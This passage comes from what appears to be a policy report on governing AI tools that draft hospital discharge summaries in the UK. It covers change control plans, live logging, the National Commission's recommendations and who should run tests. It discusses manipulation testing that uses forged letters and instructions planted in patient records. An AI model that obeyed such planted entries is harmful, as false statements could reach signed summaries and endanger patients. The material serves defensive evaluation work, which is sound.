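| Changed instructions or filters | A new request for brevity could remove a warning about conflicting entries | All the paired tests |
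| New record source, such as portal messages | More people can write what the model reads | Retrieval checks, then tests with entries from that source |
| New power to act, such as ordering blood tests | A wrong sentence can become a wrong action | Permission checks and a new hazard assessment |
| New type of attack | The old test didn't include it | A new set of entries, with controls |
| Changed review screen or sign-off | Doctors may miss more errors | Timed review by doctors |

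The last row is easy to overlook because the software that writes the draft stays the same. DeepX AI's developers considered gradually removing the step where a clinician confirms the output. The MHRA points out that this could change the product's risk, and even its legal classification, with the same model. It concludes that nobody can judge how significant a change is from its technical type alone.

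The plan for Safe Summarisation, NHS England's prototype, classed a new model as a major or minor change partly by whether it belonged to the same family as the old one. Model family may be a reasonable guide to writing style, but relying on it is risky for resistance to manipulation. Two members of the GPT-6 family had very different failure rates in OpenAI's own tests. Every new model should therefore be tested on at least the fixed list of test entries, however similar it is to the last one.

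A supplier's model can also change without an obvious update. Manufacturers told the MHRA that models from other companies can gain functions that are hard to trace to a particular update. The contract should require notice of changes and, where possible, a fixed model version. A hospital can also run the same 30 synthetic records every week and investigate if the results change.

Small additions can together take a tool beyond its purpose. The healthcare company Numan brought a weight-loss assistant to the Airlock. Workshop participants considered general diet advice to be wellness support, but they changed their view when the product combined blood results, a memory of earlier conversations and personal explanations, even though each feature seemed low-risk by itself.

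Mrs Hale's summary tool could develop in the same way. One update might let it retain information from past admissions, another might let it read portal messages, and a third might add a list of "points to consider". A false statement in one message could then influence advice at every later admission, even though no single update looked dangerous. The MHRA recommends periodic reviews of how features interact. TORTUS's live notes showed that a tool can also exceed its purpose without a new feature.

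### Change control plans

If every update needed a full reassessment, hospitals might keep using an old model with known weaknesses. A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid this. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result is acceptable and how it will restore the old version if something goes wrong. For higher-risk devices, an approved body reviews the plan at the start and does not have to reassess every change that stays within it.

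Safe Summarisation's plan covers changes to prompts, reference data, models and monitoring. Each type of change has a trigger, required evidence and human sign-off, and cannot proceed if the results miss the threshold. The plan uses the same measures, including hallucination rates, groundedness and completeness, before an update and in live monitoring.

Paired tests would fit easily into such a plan. They are needed because a new model could pass on those measures even if it repeated Mrs Hale's apixaban plan more often than the current one. The plan could state that no new model goes live until it has passed the tests that use honest mistakes, planted instructions and persuasive entries. It should also allow testers to replace the test entries, or developers will gradually fit the tool to a test they know.

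The plan should not cover changes such as adding portal messages or the power to prescribe. These create hazards that the original assessment didn't cover, so the manufacturer should have to make a new safety case. The draft British regulations of 2026 don't provide for such plans if the tool is a class I device or not a device, so the hospital would have to put the same conditions in its contract.

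### What to log in live use

Paired tests measure what happens if an entry is present. Only live monitoring can show whether such entries are turning up and whether the safeguards still work on the ward. For each draft, the system should keep:

- the versions of the model, instructions and filters
- which record entries the tool selected, and what the model received
- the draft, the signed version and the time the doctor spent on review
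- any conflict the tool flagged, and what the doctor did about it
- any action the software blocked, such as an attempt to open another patient's record

A program can compare the allergies in every signed summary with the allergy list, which is much more likely to catch one forged letter than a monthly audit of 50 drafts. A clinician has to review each mismatch, because a doctor may simply have added a new reaction. The hospital should also decide in advance who can switch the tool off and when. If even one manipulated entry is confirmed to have reached a signed summary, the hospital should suspend the record source it came from.

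Staff need a way to report problems that the software misses. Participants in the MHRA's 2025 workshop noted that many clinicians may not know that the Yellow Card scheme, best known for reporting side effects of medicines, also accepts reports about software and AI.

### The National Commission's recommendations

British regulation is moving towards this kind of repeated checking. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body that the MHRA set up to advise on a new framework, published its recommendations on 10 September. It took evidence from more than 12,000 people.

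MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the Commission's proposal that the MHRA authorise new AI models in stages, which it compares to the L-plates used by learner drivers. A hospital would first use the model under close supervision and tight limits, and the manufacturer would gain fuller authorisation by showing that the model was safe in practice. AI medical devices would then be monitored continuously throughout their working lives. The public could search for safety information about a device, including adverse incidents.

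HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes proposals for early use at healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. Contracts would set out which risks the manufacturer and the hospital each control, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Manufacturers would report falling performance and emerging risks, and could face fines for breaking the rules. The Commission found that self-declared class I status leaves the risks and benefits of many AI products poorly understood, and said that some may need more oversight before deployment.

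The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) confirms that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. The rules have not changed yet. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes by December 2026 and a 2027 consultation on which AI products count as devices and in which class. The government will explore staged authorisation and publish a full timetable by spring 2027. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the third phase of the AI Airlock will test how to monitor devices after deployment.

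Staged authorisation should work well for checking how a tool handles honest mistakes, because a few months on busy wards will produce plenty of copied plans and conflicting lists. It is less suited to manipulation, because a supervised trial at two hospitals might not encounter a single forged letter. In that case, a trial with no recorded problems would not show how the tool handles forgeries. The supervised stage should therefore include paired tests on copies of records, with a new round before each wider release.

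Continuous monitoring also needs people to do it. Jennifer Dixon runs the Health Foundation, the charity that supported the Commission's research. She said the real test would be whether the NHS has the "capacity, skills and systems" to monitor AI at scale. If most summary tools remain outside device law after the 2027 consultation, monitoring rules for medical devices won't apply to them.

### Who should run the tests

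Manufacturers, hospitals and independent bodies each have something the others lack:

| Tester | Access | Cost | Conflict of interest | Disclosure of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Prompts, retrieval and everything the model receives | One test can serve every customer | Strong, because a bad result costs sales | Can fix faults early, but has a reason to keep them quiet |
| Hospital | Its own documents, settings and doctors, but often not the prompts | High for one hospital | Weaker, though staff who chose the tool may want it to pass | The contract may restrict what it can publish |
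| Independent body | Whatever the law or the manufacturer allows | High, but hospitals can share it | Usually weakest, unless the manufacturer chooses and pays the tester | Can warn every buyer |

Leaving all the testing to hospitals would waste a lot of clinicians' time. If grading one full test takes 500 hours, 100 hospitals would spend 50,000 hours largely repeating each other's work. If an independent body ran the full test once and each hospital spent 20 hours on local checks, the total would be 2,500 hours.

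Local checks are still necessary, however. According to the MHRA, Airlock participants who discussed AI for pathology concluded that a national set of test cases might not replace validation at each site. They also wanted those cases kept independent of the manufacturer's development work, because a developer who trains on the test can pass it without improving the product. Both points apply to summary tools. A central tester can measure whether a model treats a forged letter as genuine, but only the hospital can check whether its own system passes scanned letters to the model and whether its doctors notice the resulting errors.

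The manufacturer should test every version and give buyers the results. An independent body should repeat the main tests with private entries, and each hospital should check retrieval and review. Independence matters most when one organisation has several roles. NHS England made the discharge summary tool, publishes the safety standards and advises trusts on buying digital products. These roles strengthen the case for the outside evaluation that the Royal College of GPs requested, though they don't make NHS England's results wrong.

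All of these testers need a rule for disclosing weaknesses. Publishing full details could help attackers, but saying nothing leaves other hospitals exposed. The tester should tell the manufacturer at once and agree a deadline for the fix. Hospitals that use the affected version also need to know straight away which record source is involved, what the error looks like and how to limit it, for example by excluding scanned letters for a week.
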